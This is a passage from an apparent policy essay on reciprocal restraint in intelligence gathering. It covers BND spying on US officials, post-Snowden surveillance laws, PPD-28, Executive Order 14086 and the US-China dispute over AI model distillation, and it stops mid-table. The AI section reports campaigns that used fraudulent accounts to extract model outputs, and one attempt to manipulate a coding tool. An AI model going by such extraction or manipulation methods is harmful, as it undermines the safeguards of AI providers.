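The next quarrel was over human spies. In July 2014 German authorities arrested a BND employee who had sold documents to the CIA, and the government told the CIA's senior officer in Berlin to leave the country. That September the Associated Press reported that the CIA had paused much of its spying on friendly governments in Western Europe. Its officers could still work with local intelligence services, but most could not meet the sources they had recruited inside those governments. For a time, the pause went further than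 PPD-28 or Obama's promise, neither of which covered human sources.

The CIA reportedly used the pause to consider whether spying on allies was worth the risk of exposure. It did not announce the pause, and European governments could learn of it only from the press. There is no sign that any of them did anything in return. It is unclear when the pause ended.

### What the BND was doing to its friends

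In August 2014 German media revealed that the BND had recorded calls by two American secretaries of state. It had picked up a conversation between Hillary Clinton and Kofi Annan, the former UN secretary-general, in 2012 and a satellite phone call by John Kerry in 2013. According to Truthdig's *Germany Accidentally Collected Kerry and Clinton’s Phone Calls*, *Der Spiegel* reported that the BND had caught the calls by accident during other operations.

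According to heise, Peter Altmaier, who had succeeded Pofalla as head of Merkel's Chancellery, responded to the report about Clinton by ordering the BND to stop such surveillance of allies. This was the closest any German decision came to reciprocity. The order came seven months after Obama's promise and seems to have been broader, since Clinton had not been a head of government. But Altmaier acted when newspapers revealed that the BND had done what Merkel had condemned, so exposure explains the timing of his order better than gratitude does, as it also explains the timing of PPD-28.

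In 2015 Germans learned that the BND had spied for years on institutions in EU and NATO countries, using target lists supplied by the NSA. In 2017 *Der Spiegel* reported that the BND had monitored journalists since 1999. Protothema's *BBC dismayed at German ‘BND spying on journalists’* (2017) mentions more than a dozen BBC numbers in London and Afghanistan, as well as Reuters and the *New York Times*. When Merkel testified to the parliamentary inquiry that year, she stood by her remark about friends and called the BND's failure to live up to it a "deficit." August Hanning, a former head of the BND, had been uncomfortable when asked about the remark in October 2015. He declined to comment on it, saying only that people who communicate openly must expect intelligence services to listen.

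On January 4, 2026, Holger Stark of the weekly *Die Zeit*, who had worked on the Snowden documents at *Der Spiegel*, reported that the BND had listened to Obama's calls from Air Force One. According to Brussels Signal (2026), the plane used about a dozen radio frequencies and did not encrypt all its communications securely. The BND knew the frequencies and monitored them from time to time.

The United States was not on the German government's list of countries for the BND to investigate, and the service hid what it was doing. It kept the transcripts in a single folder that only its president, his deputy and one department head could read, and they then had the transcripts destroyed. It included the findings in general reports on American policy for the Chancellery without indicating their source.

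Merkel did not know about the interception, according to Duitsland Instituut's *'Duitse inlichtingendienst BND luisterde Obama af'* (2026). If this is right, her office was reading intelligence from Obama's phone calls while she protested about her own phone, and Altmaier could not have known how much spying his order needed to stop. Leaders can hardly match another government's restraint if they don't know what their own spies are doing.

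The report depends on unnamed insiders, the BND has refused to comment, there are no transcripts left to check, and the starting date is uncertain. But the earlier recordings of Clinton and Kerry make the story easier to believe. They also suggest how the eavesdropping might have begun, since a service that collects satellite and radio traffic in bulk will sometimes hear people it was not looking for. By the time the BND was keeping a special folder, though, it had decided that it wanted the calls.

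None of this amounts to exploiting American restraint. The BND benefited from poor encryption on an American plane, and the NSA's decision not to monitor Merkel's phone did not make Obama's calls easier to intercept.

### The 2016 law

Before 2016, German law said very little about how the BND could spy on foreigners abroad. The service intercepted their communications under a general clause that gave it the task of collecting foreign intelligence, according to a later government bill published by the Deutscher Bundestag, the German parliament. This lack of clear rules was the main reason for the criticism of the BND, according to a working paper from the Bundesakademie für Sicherheitspolitik (2016), the government's security policy academy.

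In October 2016, the German parliament passed a law limiting the reasons for which the BND could target EU institutions, the public authorities of EU member states and EU citizens. The law also banned economic espionage, much like the American rule against stealing secrets for companies. According to *BND-Reform 2.0* (Wetzling and Moßbrucker, 2020), the government meant the law to bring the BND's mass surveillance under proper legal control after what the parliamentary inquiry had found.

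That inquiry began because of Snowden's disclosures, so it was American spying, not American restraint, that helped to change German law. If Germany had been responding to Obama's restraint in kind, it would have given Americans some special protection, but the law favored Europeans and left Americans with the much weaker rules for everyone else.

### The Constitutional Court's ruling

Foreign journalists challenged the 2016 law with the help of Reporters Without Borders and a German civil-rights group. On May 19, 2020, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in their favor. It held that the German constitution's protection of private communications binds German authorities even when they spy on foreigners abroad, and that the BND's rules violated that protection.

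The court did not end this kind of surveillance. It considered foreign intelligence important enough to give parliament a good deal of freedom. But Schantz (2026), in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf des Gesetzes zur Reform der Nachrichtendienste*, a legal opinion for the civil-rights group, lists several conditions that the court attached:

- The BND may not monitor all telecommunications traffic, so the law has to limit both the volume it takes and the routes it takes it from.
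- It must filter out communications between people inside Germany.
- Its main task must remain informing the government about foreign affairs. It can also give early warning of dangers from abroad, if they are serious enough to affect Germany's position in the world.

The court gave parliament until the end of December 2021 to replace the law (Bundesregierung, 2020). Parliament passed the federal government's replacement in March 2021. The new law limited the BND to 30 percent of the capacity of the world's telecommunications networks and created an Independent Control Council to approve important surveillance measures in advance.

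An American in Ohio now had a firmer legal claim against the BND than a German had against the NSA under PPD-28. A president could revoke PPD-28 with a signature, but the German protection came from the constitution, and foreigners had just enforced it in court. Scandal played some part by leading to the 2016 law and giving journalists a reason to sue, but the court reached its decision by interpreting the German constitution and did not need an American example.

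### Wider powers in 2026

On November 13, 2026, the Bundestag voted 308 to 190, with 71 abstentions, to expand the powers of the BND and the domestic intelligence service (Deutscher Bundestag, *Gesetzentwurf zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts*, 2026). After the cabinet approved the bill in August, Grosswald's *Berlin's Cabinet Adopts the Intelligence Reform Giving BND and BfV Active Measures* called it the most extensive rewrite of German intelligence law since the services were founded. For the first time, the BND could act against foreign threats as well as report them, for example by shutting down the servers of state-backed hackers.

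The German government justified the reform by pointing to sabotage and spying by Russia, China and Iran, including plans to attack German arms executives, according to beck-aktuell's *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen* (2026). It also wanted to depend less on its allies, since Germany had prevented several terrorist attacks only because foreign services, including American ones, had supplied the decisive tip. Neither reason had much to do with privacy. Obama had said in 2014 that some of the NSA's loudest critics privately relied on what it collected, and in 2026 the German government said much the same publicly. An earlier draft would have allowed the BND to store internet content in bulk and hack companies such as Google, and heise's *BND should be allowed to hack IT giants and monitor internet nodes* described the aim as ending dependence on the NSA.

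The Constitutional Court had required part of the reform, giving the government until the end of 2026 to repair the rules for intercepting communications between Germany and other countries. That deadline explains why a new law was needed that year, but the court had not asked for the law to add new powers.

German politicians also looked at what other countries allowed. The Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Bundesregierung gibt Nachrichtendiensten Lizenz zum Stören* (2026) describes the German services' powers as very limited compared with those of Britain and France. In *Es reicht nicht aus nur Informationen zu beschaffen* (2026), an interview from his time as head of the Chancellery, Thorsten Frei defended storing data for longer because partner services had done so for years, some keeping it much longer than Germany was proposing. Even Konstantin von Notz, a Green member of parliament who disliked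 much of the bill, wanted the BND to be the equal of its partners and to do things the law did not yet allow. In the first debate on the bill, as summarized in *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht* (Hausding, 2026), speakers from all five parliamentary groups argued about Russia, the Stasi and civil rights, but none mentioned American limits on spying.

Germany was therefore following its allies, but by copying their surveillance powers. This is understandable, since a service that collects less has less to trade with its partners and has to ask them for favors. The same incentive may generally discourage friendly countries from matching each other's restraint, because intelligence sharing rewards the country that spies the most.

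The reform kept some limits on spying on foreigners, though critics doubted that they would work. In the July 2026 draft, the government proposed to halve the BND's cap from 30 to 15 percent. Schantz welcomed the lower number but thought the cap would have almost no effect, because it was based on the networks' capacity rather than their traffic. Even the largest German internet exchange normally uses no more than 15 percent of its capacity. If a cable can carry 100 gigabits a second and carries 15, the BND can copy everything on it and stay within the cap. The cap also applied to all networks together, so the BND could take far more than 15 percent from the ones it cared about.

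Schantz made two other objections that matter to foreigners. The draft let the BND use metadata from communications between foreigners whenever foreign intelligence work required it, even without a particular threat. It also let the service pass unfiltered data to the German armed forces and to foreign partners. But Schantz thought the draft improved the ban on economic espionage.

### Britain and France

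Britain and France also rewrote their surveillance laws after 2013. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of November 2016 allows its agencies to intercept communications in bulk if their main purpose is to obtain those of people outside the British Islands. A minister issues the warrant and a judicial commissioner must approve it. Analysts usually need a further warrant to search this material for the messages of someone known to be in the British Islands, but not for those of someone elsewhere. This extra protection depends on people's location rather than their nationality, so a British student loses it while in New York. Wherever people are, the Act requires surveillance to be necessary and proportionate, and agencies must destroy material they no longer have grounds to keep.

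France's law of November 2015 lets the prime minister authorize surveillance of communications sent or received abroad. It resembles PPD-28 more closely because it limits how long the agencies can keep foreigners' data. They must delete the content of a message within a year of first using it and within four years of collecting it. They can keep records of who contacted whom for six years and encrypted material for up to eight. PPD-28 normally allowed five years for unevaluated information, whether it was content or contact records. But French agencies can also spy to promote the country's major economic, industrial and scientific interests, a purpose far broader than any of the six uses PPD-28 allowed for bulk data. A foreigner who suspects surveillance can ask an oversight commission to look into it but cannot take the case directly to court.

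Neither law was a reply to PPD-28. The British government needed a new act because an earlier one was due to expire at the end of 2016, and Snowden's documents had made the old rules on bulk interception hard to defend. In France, the Constitutional Council had struck down a first version of the law in July 2015 because parliament had not said how the agencies should use, store and destroy what they collected. As in Germany, judges did more than diplomats to protect foreigners.

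### Whether PPD-28 inspired anyone

Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins, the two members of the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board who thought agencies were applying PPD-28 too widely, also had doubts about its purpose. In a December 2016 statement printed with the board's review, they objected to treating foreigners like Americans when other nations' intelligence services did not reciprocate and "have not been inspired to do so by PPD-28."

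Brand and Collins make two claims, one about how other countries treated Americans and one about what influenced those countries. The first was mostly right when they wrote it. Germany had just passed a law that protected Europeans and largely left out Americans, and the new British act gave its strongest safeguards to people in the British Islands. France was a partial exception because of its time limits. Later disclosures about the BND and Air Force One, which Brand and Collins could not have known about, strengthen their claim about 2016.

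Their first claim no longer holds for Germany. Since 2020 German law has recognized that Americans abroad have a constitutional right to private communications. Critics quoted in DW's *Unconstitutional?* (2026) accused the cabinet's bill of August 2026 of crossing red lines, but even that bill let the BND keep content from strategic surveillance for only six months and traffic data for twelve. Under PPD-28, the NSA could keep a German's unread email for five years, ten times as long as the bill allowed for content.

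The claim about influence has held up much better. Courts, expiring laws and scandals are enough to explain the German, British and French changes, and no foreign official is known to have cited PPD-28 as the reason for spying less. It could still have had some influence in private, since intelligence services rarely explain why they drop a target. James Dempsey and Patricia Wald, the board members who defended PPD-28, did not claim that foreign spies had followed it. They cited a commercial benefit, saying its protections had helped restore a legal framework that let American companies handle Europeans' data.

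## How the 2022 executive order made American limits conditional

The commercial benefit of PPD-28 ended on July 16, 2020, when the EU's highest court ruled that the directive did not protect Europeans well enough and struck down the arrangement under which thousands of American companies received data from the EU. In October 2022 President Biden replaced most of PPD-28 with Executive Order 14086. The new order gives foreigners a way to complain about American surveillance, but only if their own country has appropriate safeguards for Americans' data, whereas PPD-28 had set no conditions for other governments to meet.

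### Why PPD-28 failed in the European court

EU law generally forbids companies to send personal data to countries that don't protect it adequately. The European Commission had twice decided that the United States did, and the Court of Justice of the European Union annulled both decisions because of American surveillance laws and the lack of legal remedies, according to noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*. noyb is the campaign group of Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer whose complaints led to both rulings. The 2020 ruling, known as Schrems II, ended an arrangement called Privacy Shield. The Commission had relied heavily on PPD-28 when it approved the arrangement in 2016.

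The court's first objection was about proportionality. Under EU law, a government may interfere with privacy only as far as is strictly necessary, and the law must clearly define the limits of that interference. The court found no such limits for foreigners in Section 702, which covers surveillance from within the United States. Under PPD-28, agencies could still collect data on its way to the United States without judicial review, and the court thought the directive left the scope of this collection too vague.

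It also objected that PPD-28 gave Europeans no rights they could enforce in court. Privacy Shield had added an ombudsperson in the State Department to handle complaints, but this official belonged to the executive branch and could not give the intelligence agencies binding orders.

More than 5,000 companies had been using Privacy Shield. They could switch to standard contracts approved by the Commission, but these were risky as long as American surveillance law stayed the same. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta, Facebook's parent company, €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States under such contracts. The Biden administration said data flows supported an economic relationship worth $7.1 trillion, though most of that trade would have survived without Privacy Shield.

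American officials had reason to complain of a double standard. EU law largely leaves national security to the member states, so the court could hold the NSA to a standard it could seldom apply to French or German spies. Biden's condition looks like a response to this complaint.

### What the order permits and forbids

*Executive Order 14086* (2022) lists twelve legitimate objectives for all signals intelligence, not only for bulk data. Some are narrow, such as rescuing hostages. Others are very broad, such as understanding the intentions of foreign governments to protect national security, and assessing global threats like climate change and political instability. Monitoring an allied chancellor's phone could fall under one of these objectives. The president can add objectives, and can keep the additions secret if publishing them would endanger national security.

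Agencies may not collect signals intelligence to suppress dissent or the press, to restrict legitimate privacy interests or the right to a lawyer, or to disadvantage people because of traits such as ethnicity or religion. The order also keeps the ban on stealing trade secrets for American companies.

| | PPD-28 | Executive Order 14086 |
|---|---|---|
| **Purposes** | Six for using bulk data | Twelve for all collection, of which agencies can use bulk data for about six |
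| **Test for collecting** | "As tailored as feasible" | Also necessary for an approved intelligence priority, and proportionate to it |
| **When to collect in bulk** | No specific test | Only if targeted collection cannot reasonably get the information |
| **Bulk data held temporarily for targeting** | Exempt, with "temporarily" undefined | Exempt only during the first technical phase, after which the agency must delete it |
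| **Complaints by foreigners** | None | Review by an official, then by a special court |

The rule on temporary data closes one of the larger gaps in PPD-28. The new tests of necessity and proportionality are harder to judge. The terms come from European law, but American officials interpret them. Signals intelligence can count as necessary even if an agency could get the same information another way, although the agency must consider less intrusive methods and prefer them where feasible and appropriate. The order also requires the review court to follow US Supreme Court decisions, including those on deference to national security officials. A European judge applying the same terms might well reach a different result.

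### What remains of PPD-28

On the same day as the order, Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Partial Revocation of Presidential Policy Directive 28* (2022), which revoked everything in PPD-28 except section 3, section 6 and the classified annex. Section 3, which the annex supplements, covers the regular review of intelligence priorities. Section 6 contains only general legal provisions.

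The memorandum justifies keeping this review on the grounds that improper disclosure of spying could damage national security. The rules that protected foreigners have moved to a new order, while the part of PPD-28 still in force protects the United States from embarrassment.

### How a complaint works

Suppose that in 2024 the engineer in Portugal stored her emails about valves with an American cloud company. She suspects that the NSA has read them illegally.

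1. She complains to the Portuguese data protection authority, which sends the complaint to Washington. She doesn't have to show that anyone actually spied on her.
2. The Civil Liberties Protection Officer, an official in ODNI, investigates. If the officer finds a violation, the agencies must correct it, for example by deleting data or recalling reports.
3. The officer replies that the review either found no violation or led to a remedy. Everyone gets the same reply, so she can't tell which it was.
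4. She or an intelligence agency can then ask the Data Protection Review Court to look at the case. Three judges from outside the government hear it, and a special advocate with a security clearance argues for her interests.
5. The court's decision binds the agencies, but she receives another reply that could mean either result.

The binding decisions are an improvement on the ombudsperson. The Director of National Intelligence may not interfere with the officer's review, and the Attorney General can remove the judges only for causes such as misconduct or incapacity. But the engineer must decide whether to appeal a decision she can't read, and the court that would hear her appeal is part of the Justice Department rather than the judiciary.

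The process also covers less than the order's other safeguards. A complaint must concern data transferred to the United States from a designated country after the designation took effect. If the NSA had copied the engineer's email from a cable between Portugal and Turkey, she probably could not have used the process. Her Turkish customer could not use it either way, because the United States has not designated Turkey.

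### The condition for other countries

The Attorney General can designate a country, or a group such as the EU, as a "qualifying state" after consulting the secretaries of state and commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Section 3(f) of the White House order sets three conditions:

- The country's laws "require appropriate safeguards in the conduct of signals intelligence activities" for Americans' personal information transferred from the United States to its territory.
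- The country permits, or is likely to permit, transfers of personal information to and from the United States for commercial purposes.
- Designation "would advance the national interests of the United States."

The Attorney General can withdraw a designation if the country stops meeting any of these conditions.

The rule requires less reciprocity than it seems. Its standard is "appropriate" safeguards, while the EU demands that American protection be "essentially equivalent" to its own. It applies to what a country's laws require, so a country would not necessarily lose the designation if its intelligence service secretly broke the law, or hid its work from its own government as the BND did with Obama's calls. It also does not cover Americans' data that a foreign service collects outside its own territory, unless someone had transferred the data there from the United States.

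Most of the order also falls outside this condition. The limits on purposes, necessity and proportionality apply to people of every nationality, wherever they live. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Initial Comments on the Attorney General's Finding of "Reciprocal" Privacy Protections* describes all of the safeguards as depending on designation, but section 3(f) applies only to the complaint process. Americans would therefore gain little bargaining power over a country that didn't care whether its citizens could complain. Even if China spied on Americans without restraint, for example, the order would still limit what the NSA could collect about Chinese citizens.

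### How the EU and Britain qualified

Attorney General Merrick Garland signed the EU's designation on June 30, 2023, along with those of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The Department of Justice's *Attorney General Designations of the European Union, Iceland, Liechtenstein, and Norway* (2023) records that he made it effective only when the European Commission approved data transfers to the United States. The Commission did so on July 10, creating the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. The United States had given Europeans a complaint process in exchange for access to data, and neither side had promised to spy less.

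Garland's reasons are in a 34-page memorandum by the Justice Department's National Security Division. It compared the American order with the case law of the European Court of Human Rights and a declaration by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, and found the three broadly similar. The human rights court is separate from the EU's court and can rule on national security surveillance by European governments.

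According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, the Justice Department acknowledged in the memorandum that American safeguards were stricter than those of EU member states in some ways. It accepted these differences, reasoning that democracies with different histories and institutions could legitimately protect privacy in different ways. European law is stricter in at least one respect. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2021 that an independent body must authorize bulk interception in advance, which Biden's order does not require.

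Britain had left the EU, so it needed its own designation. The UK Government submitted a paper to the Attorney General as evidence that British law met the standard, and Garland designated the country on September 18, 2023, according to the Department of Justice's *Executive Order 14086* page. Switzerland followed in June 2024. The Department of Justice's *Attorney General Designation of Switzerland as a “Qualifying State”* (2024) again made the effective date depend on the other side's action, here a change in Swiss rules to allow data transfers to the United States.

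There is no sign that any of these governments limited its spying to qualify. The main British, French and German surveillance laws all predated the order. Since Garland designated them, Britain and Germany have both moved to loosen limits on their spying. In April 2024, seven months after its designation, Britain relaxed the rules on how its agencies hold large datasets about people with little expectation of privacy. In November 2026, the German parliament voted to widen the BND's powers.

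These changes don't necessarily make the two countries' safeguards inappropriate, but they suggest that neither government much feared losing its designation, and with good reason. If the Attorney General withdrew the EU's designation, Europeans would lose the complaint process, and the Commission would have little basis for keeping the framework. American companies would suffer along with European ones. That makes the threat of withdrawal hard to believe, especially since a foreign service's misuse of Americans' data is hard to prove.

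### The OECD declaration

In December 2022, two months after Biden's order, the OECD's members and the EU adopted the declaration that Garland's staff relied on. It sets out seven principles for government access to personal data held by companies. Access must have a legal basis and a legitimate aim, and governments should have rules for prior approval, data handling, transparency, oversight and redress. The signatories rejected access that is unconstrained, arbitrary or disproportionate.

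The declaration was the nearest thing to mutual restraint in the episode, because allies with large intelligence services publicly endorsed the same limits. But it isn't legally binding, and it describes what the signatories said they already did. It also covers data held by companies, so it doesn't clearly limit a service that itself taps a cable abroad or intercepts a satellite signal. Officials had been working on it since 2020, so Biden's order cannot have started the effort. Governments have mainly used it as a common text to cite when they want to trust each other's safeguards, as the Justice Department did.

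### A watchdog without a quorum

The order relies on PCLOB, the oversight board that had reviewed PPD-28, for much of the checking. Since Congress made the board independent, Biden could only encourage it to review the agencies' new procedures and to certify each year that the complaint process was working properly. The Attorney General must also consult it when choosing judges for the review court.

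In January 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, leaving one member, too few for a quorum. That September the board's staff published a report finding that the agencies' procedures complied with the order. The finding is useful because the staff knew the agencies and had no obvious reason to flatter them, but it does not show whether the agencies follow the order in practice. The report also lacked the authority of a board decision. The order requires agencies to address every recommendation in a PCLOB review within 180 days, but it is doubtful whether this duty applies to a report the board could not vote on.

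### The framework in court

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's 2023 decision. He argued that the Data Protection Review Court was not independent and that American agencies could collect data in bulk without prior authorization. The General Court rejected his case on September 3, 2025 (Wery 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*). It found that the review court's judges had enough guarantees of independence, and held that under Schrems II, bulk collection must be open to review by a court afterward but does not need its approval beforehand.

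The General Court judged the framework as it stood in 2023, so PCLOB's later loss of its quorum could not count against it. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice, which had already struck down the two earlier arrangements. Duball (2026) reported in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* on November 19, 2026 that the appeal was still pending. More than 3,700 companies and other organizations were taking part in the framework by then.

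Critics gained another argument on June 29, 2026, when the US Supreme Court, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, upheld the president's removal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces the privacy promises that companies make under the framework, and noyb counted 259 places where the European Commission's decision relied on the agency. In July, the EU's data protection regulators asked the Commission to review the framework, and Schrems was preparing a new case.

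Louisa Klingvall, the European Commission official responsible for data flows, replied that the decision mainly affected the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data. She is probably right about what the case decided, because Congress never gave the review court the protection it gave the FTC. The independence of the court's judges comes from Biden's order and the regulations issued under it. noyb's more basic complaint, that the president can change that order at any moment, was just as true before the Supreme Court ruled.

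### How long the limits can last

Presidents have so far left these limits in place. Trump kept PPD-28 in his first term, and Executive Order 14086 was still in force almost two years into his second, when Duball reported on the framework. At the same conference, a Commerce Department official from Trump's administration defended the framework as sound. Trade is the most likely reason. Revoking PPD-28 would have annoyed allies and given the EU more reason to block data transfers, but revoking the new order would almost certainly end the framework, and thousands of companies would blame the president.

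The same pressure does little to stop quiet violations. If a president revoked the order publicly, the Commission would know that day. If an agency collected more than was necessary, Europeans would probably never find out. Complaints wouldn't reveal it, because the replies never disclose a violation, and PCLOB can't do much without members. A president who wanted more freedom to spy would therefore do better to leave the order's text alone and weaken the people who enforce it, or to add a secret objective.

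Congress could make the limits harder to withdraw by writing them into law, but recent events suggest it has other priorities. Section 702 was due to expire at midnight on June 12, 2026. CBS News reported in *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* that Democrats opposed an extension because Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing official, to oversee the intelligence agencies. Pulte briefly ran ODNI, which handles foreigners' complaints. Congress did not extend the law in time, and it lapsed.

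The surveillance continued anyway, because existing court orders let the agencies keep collecting until March 17, 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). In November 2026 the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, were trying to renew the law before the new Congress met in January. Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that supporters wanted to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill. Congress had not renewed the law by November 20.

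If Section 702 ends in March, the United States will have given up one of the powers that the European court criticized in 2020, but Europe will have had little to do with it. The main reform Section 702's opponents want is a warrant requirement to protect Americans whose messages the NSA picks up along with foreigners'. The agencies could also try to replace some of the lost intelligence by collecting more abroad under Executive Order 12333, where they don't need a court's approval. Foreigners would then depend even more on the 2022 order, which the president can revoke.

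## Should the leading AI power refrain from stealing its rivals' technology?

Executive Order 14086 kept the US ban on stealing trade secrets to help American companies. Artificial intelligence is likely to make that ban harder to keep, because a training method that makes a company's chatbot more profitable can also improve an army's planning software. The US government accuses Chinese companies of copying American models on a huge scale. It could respond by stealing technology from Chinese labs, or it could promise not to, without a matching promise from China.

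In late 2026 the United States still leads in AI, but only by months. Lohn's April testimony to a congressional commission, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026), put Chinese models about half a year behind the leading American ones. Mahmood's paper for the America First Policy Institute, *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (2026), put the lead at seven months. In June, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that China had narrowed the gap faster than intelligence agencies expected.

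Lohn thinks the United States and China are pursuing different goals in AI. American companies want the most capable system whatever it costs, while Chinese companies offer free models that are good enough for many uses. These models are often open-weight, which means their developers publish the numbers the model learned in training so that anyone can download and run it.

### The distillation dispute

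Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translating them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The case appears in a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

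AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. American companies object when competitors distill their models, because their terms of service restrict using a model's outputs to build a rival. They also object to the methods. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with its Claude model. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a single account may not have looked very different from a busy customer's.

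The White House took up the complaint on April 23, when Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, sent a memo to the heads of federal agencies. He accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. He also said the administration would share intelligence about the campaigns with American AI companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. The memo did not name the companies responsible (Defense One, 2026).

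On September 8 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese AI firms in an advisory. The accusations below come from Stan (2026), *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

| Company | What the agencies say it did |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Ran organized campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models from late 2024 |
| Moonshot AI | Took millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT for its Kimi models, starting in mid-2025 |
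| Alibaba | Distilled Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Extracted data on how models reason and learn, and tried to manipulate Anthropic's coding tool |
| StepFun | Took reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.AI | Extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

The agencies probably overstated the importance of distillation when they called it "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build their models. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, thought distillation was unlikely to be even the primary factor. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from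 Freeriding on American AI*, pointed out that the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 model came mainly from a change in its training method.

Mahmood thinks distillation explains much more. Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones since early 2025, and he argues that a cycle of copying and release would produce this pattern more readily than independent invention. But one would also expect a steady gap from companies that follow the same research with fewer chips.

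China denies wrongdoing. The day after the advisory, its commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. In July it had said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026). Xiao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues more mildly in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that the law on distillation is ambiguous and that Washington is turning a technical dispute into a security threat.

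Distillation is a legitimate technique, but that does not answer the complaint about fake accounts. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* reports that the American agencies' own advisory recognized distillation as legitimate and useful. Fedasiuk argues that the offense is fraud, meaning the use of invented identities and systems built to evade detection. He would consider it fair competition to distill a model that its developer deliberately made open, which covers much of what American companies could do with Chinese models.

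Chinese officials were slightly more flexible in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they told American officials they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

### Why stealing a model is different

Toner explains that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of training, mostly by supplying training data, but the developer still has to build and train its own model. Someone who steals a model's weights has the model itself, avoids months of research and a training bill of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and can modify the model freely. A leading model's weights probably take up several terabytes, which is difficult but possible to smuggle out of a company's network.

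Training methods are also valuable and much easier to carry. Toner writes that such a secret may fit in a few sentences, perhaps one, and that researchers often take these secrets with them when they change jobs. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing large amounts of confidential information, much of it about Google's AI chips. Mahmood reports that some people in the industry believe foreign states regularly steal the weights of leading models, but neither he nor Toner cites a confirmed case.

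Distillation also differs from the other spying in this history because companies do it, using a product that is for sale. The American agencies wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness," according to Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. Being aware of distillation falls short of the knowing support for cyber theft that Xi renounced in 2015. Lohn adds that it is uncertain whether distillation breaks American laws on computer crime, copyright or economic espionage. The dispute is therefore weak evidence of what Chinese spies would do if American spies held back.

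### What is known about American spying on Chinese labs

There is little public evidence that American agencies steal from Chinese AI companies. In May 2026, China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign spy agencies were targeting AI and rare earths, according to Global Times' *Foreign spy agencies target China's core sectors, rare earths and AI* (2026). Chinascope's *China's Ministry of State Security Warns of Espionage Threats* describes a similar warning about rare earths, semiconductors and data, in which the ministry highlighted a foreign metals company that had bribed a manager at a Chinese rare earth firm. No Chinese official seems to have publicly accused the United States of stealing a particular lab's weights or methods.

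China would have good reason to publicize such a theft, since proof would help it answer the accusations about distillation. But it may not have noticed a theft, or may not want to reveal how it found out. China's public silence is therefore only weak evidence that American agencies haven't stolen from Chinese labs.

The United States looks for sources in China. In February 2026 the CIA published a Chinese-language recruitment video apparently aimed at disaffected military officers, according to AFP's *Beijing vows 'measures' after CIA Chinese-language recruitment ad* (2026). The NSA's part in the September advisory suggests that intercepted messages might have contributed to it. But a month earlier, Fedasiuk had written that the evidence so far came from the American companies' own investigations.

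### Watching, copying and passing on

An American agency with access to a Chinese lab's systems could use that access in three ways. It could read messages and test results to judge how far the lab's work had advanced. It could copy the lab's model weights or methods for the government's own use. Or it could pass what it had copied to American companies.

Watching is closest to what the Cipher Bureau did in 1921. Hughes learned from the decrypts what Japan would accept, but the United States did not gain any Japanese ships from them. Copied weights are more like a ship, because whoever has them can use them. If the agency then gives the weights to an American company, the Chinese lab may also lose customers.

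When a company does not release its model, spying to learn what the model can do is hard to separate from copying it. Lohn observed in April that outsiders could not try Anthropic's Mythos model, so China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. An American agency would have the same problem with a secret Chinese model. It might be able to use a stolen password to test the model on the lab's computers without copying the weights, but the lab could notice a long series of tests. Open-weight models don't pose this problem because anyone, including the agency, can download them.

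### Four requests under the current rule

Suppose an agency receives four requests and has to apply the trade-secrets clause of Executive Order 14086, which allows collection for national security but not for competitive advantage.

| Request | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept a Chinese lab's test results to estimate how well its next model can attack computer networks | Allowed | The purpose is national security, and no company receives anything. |
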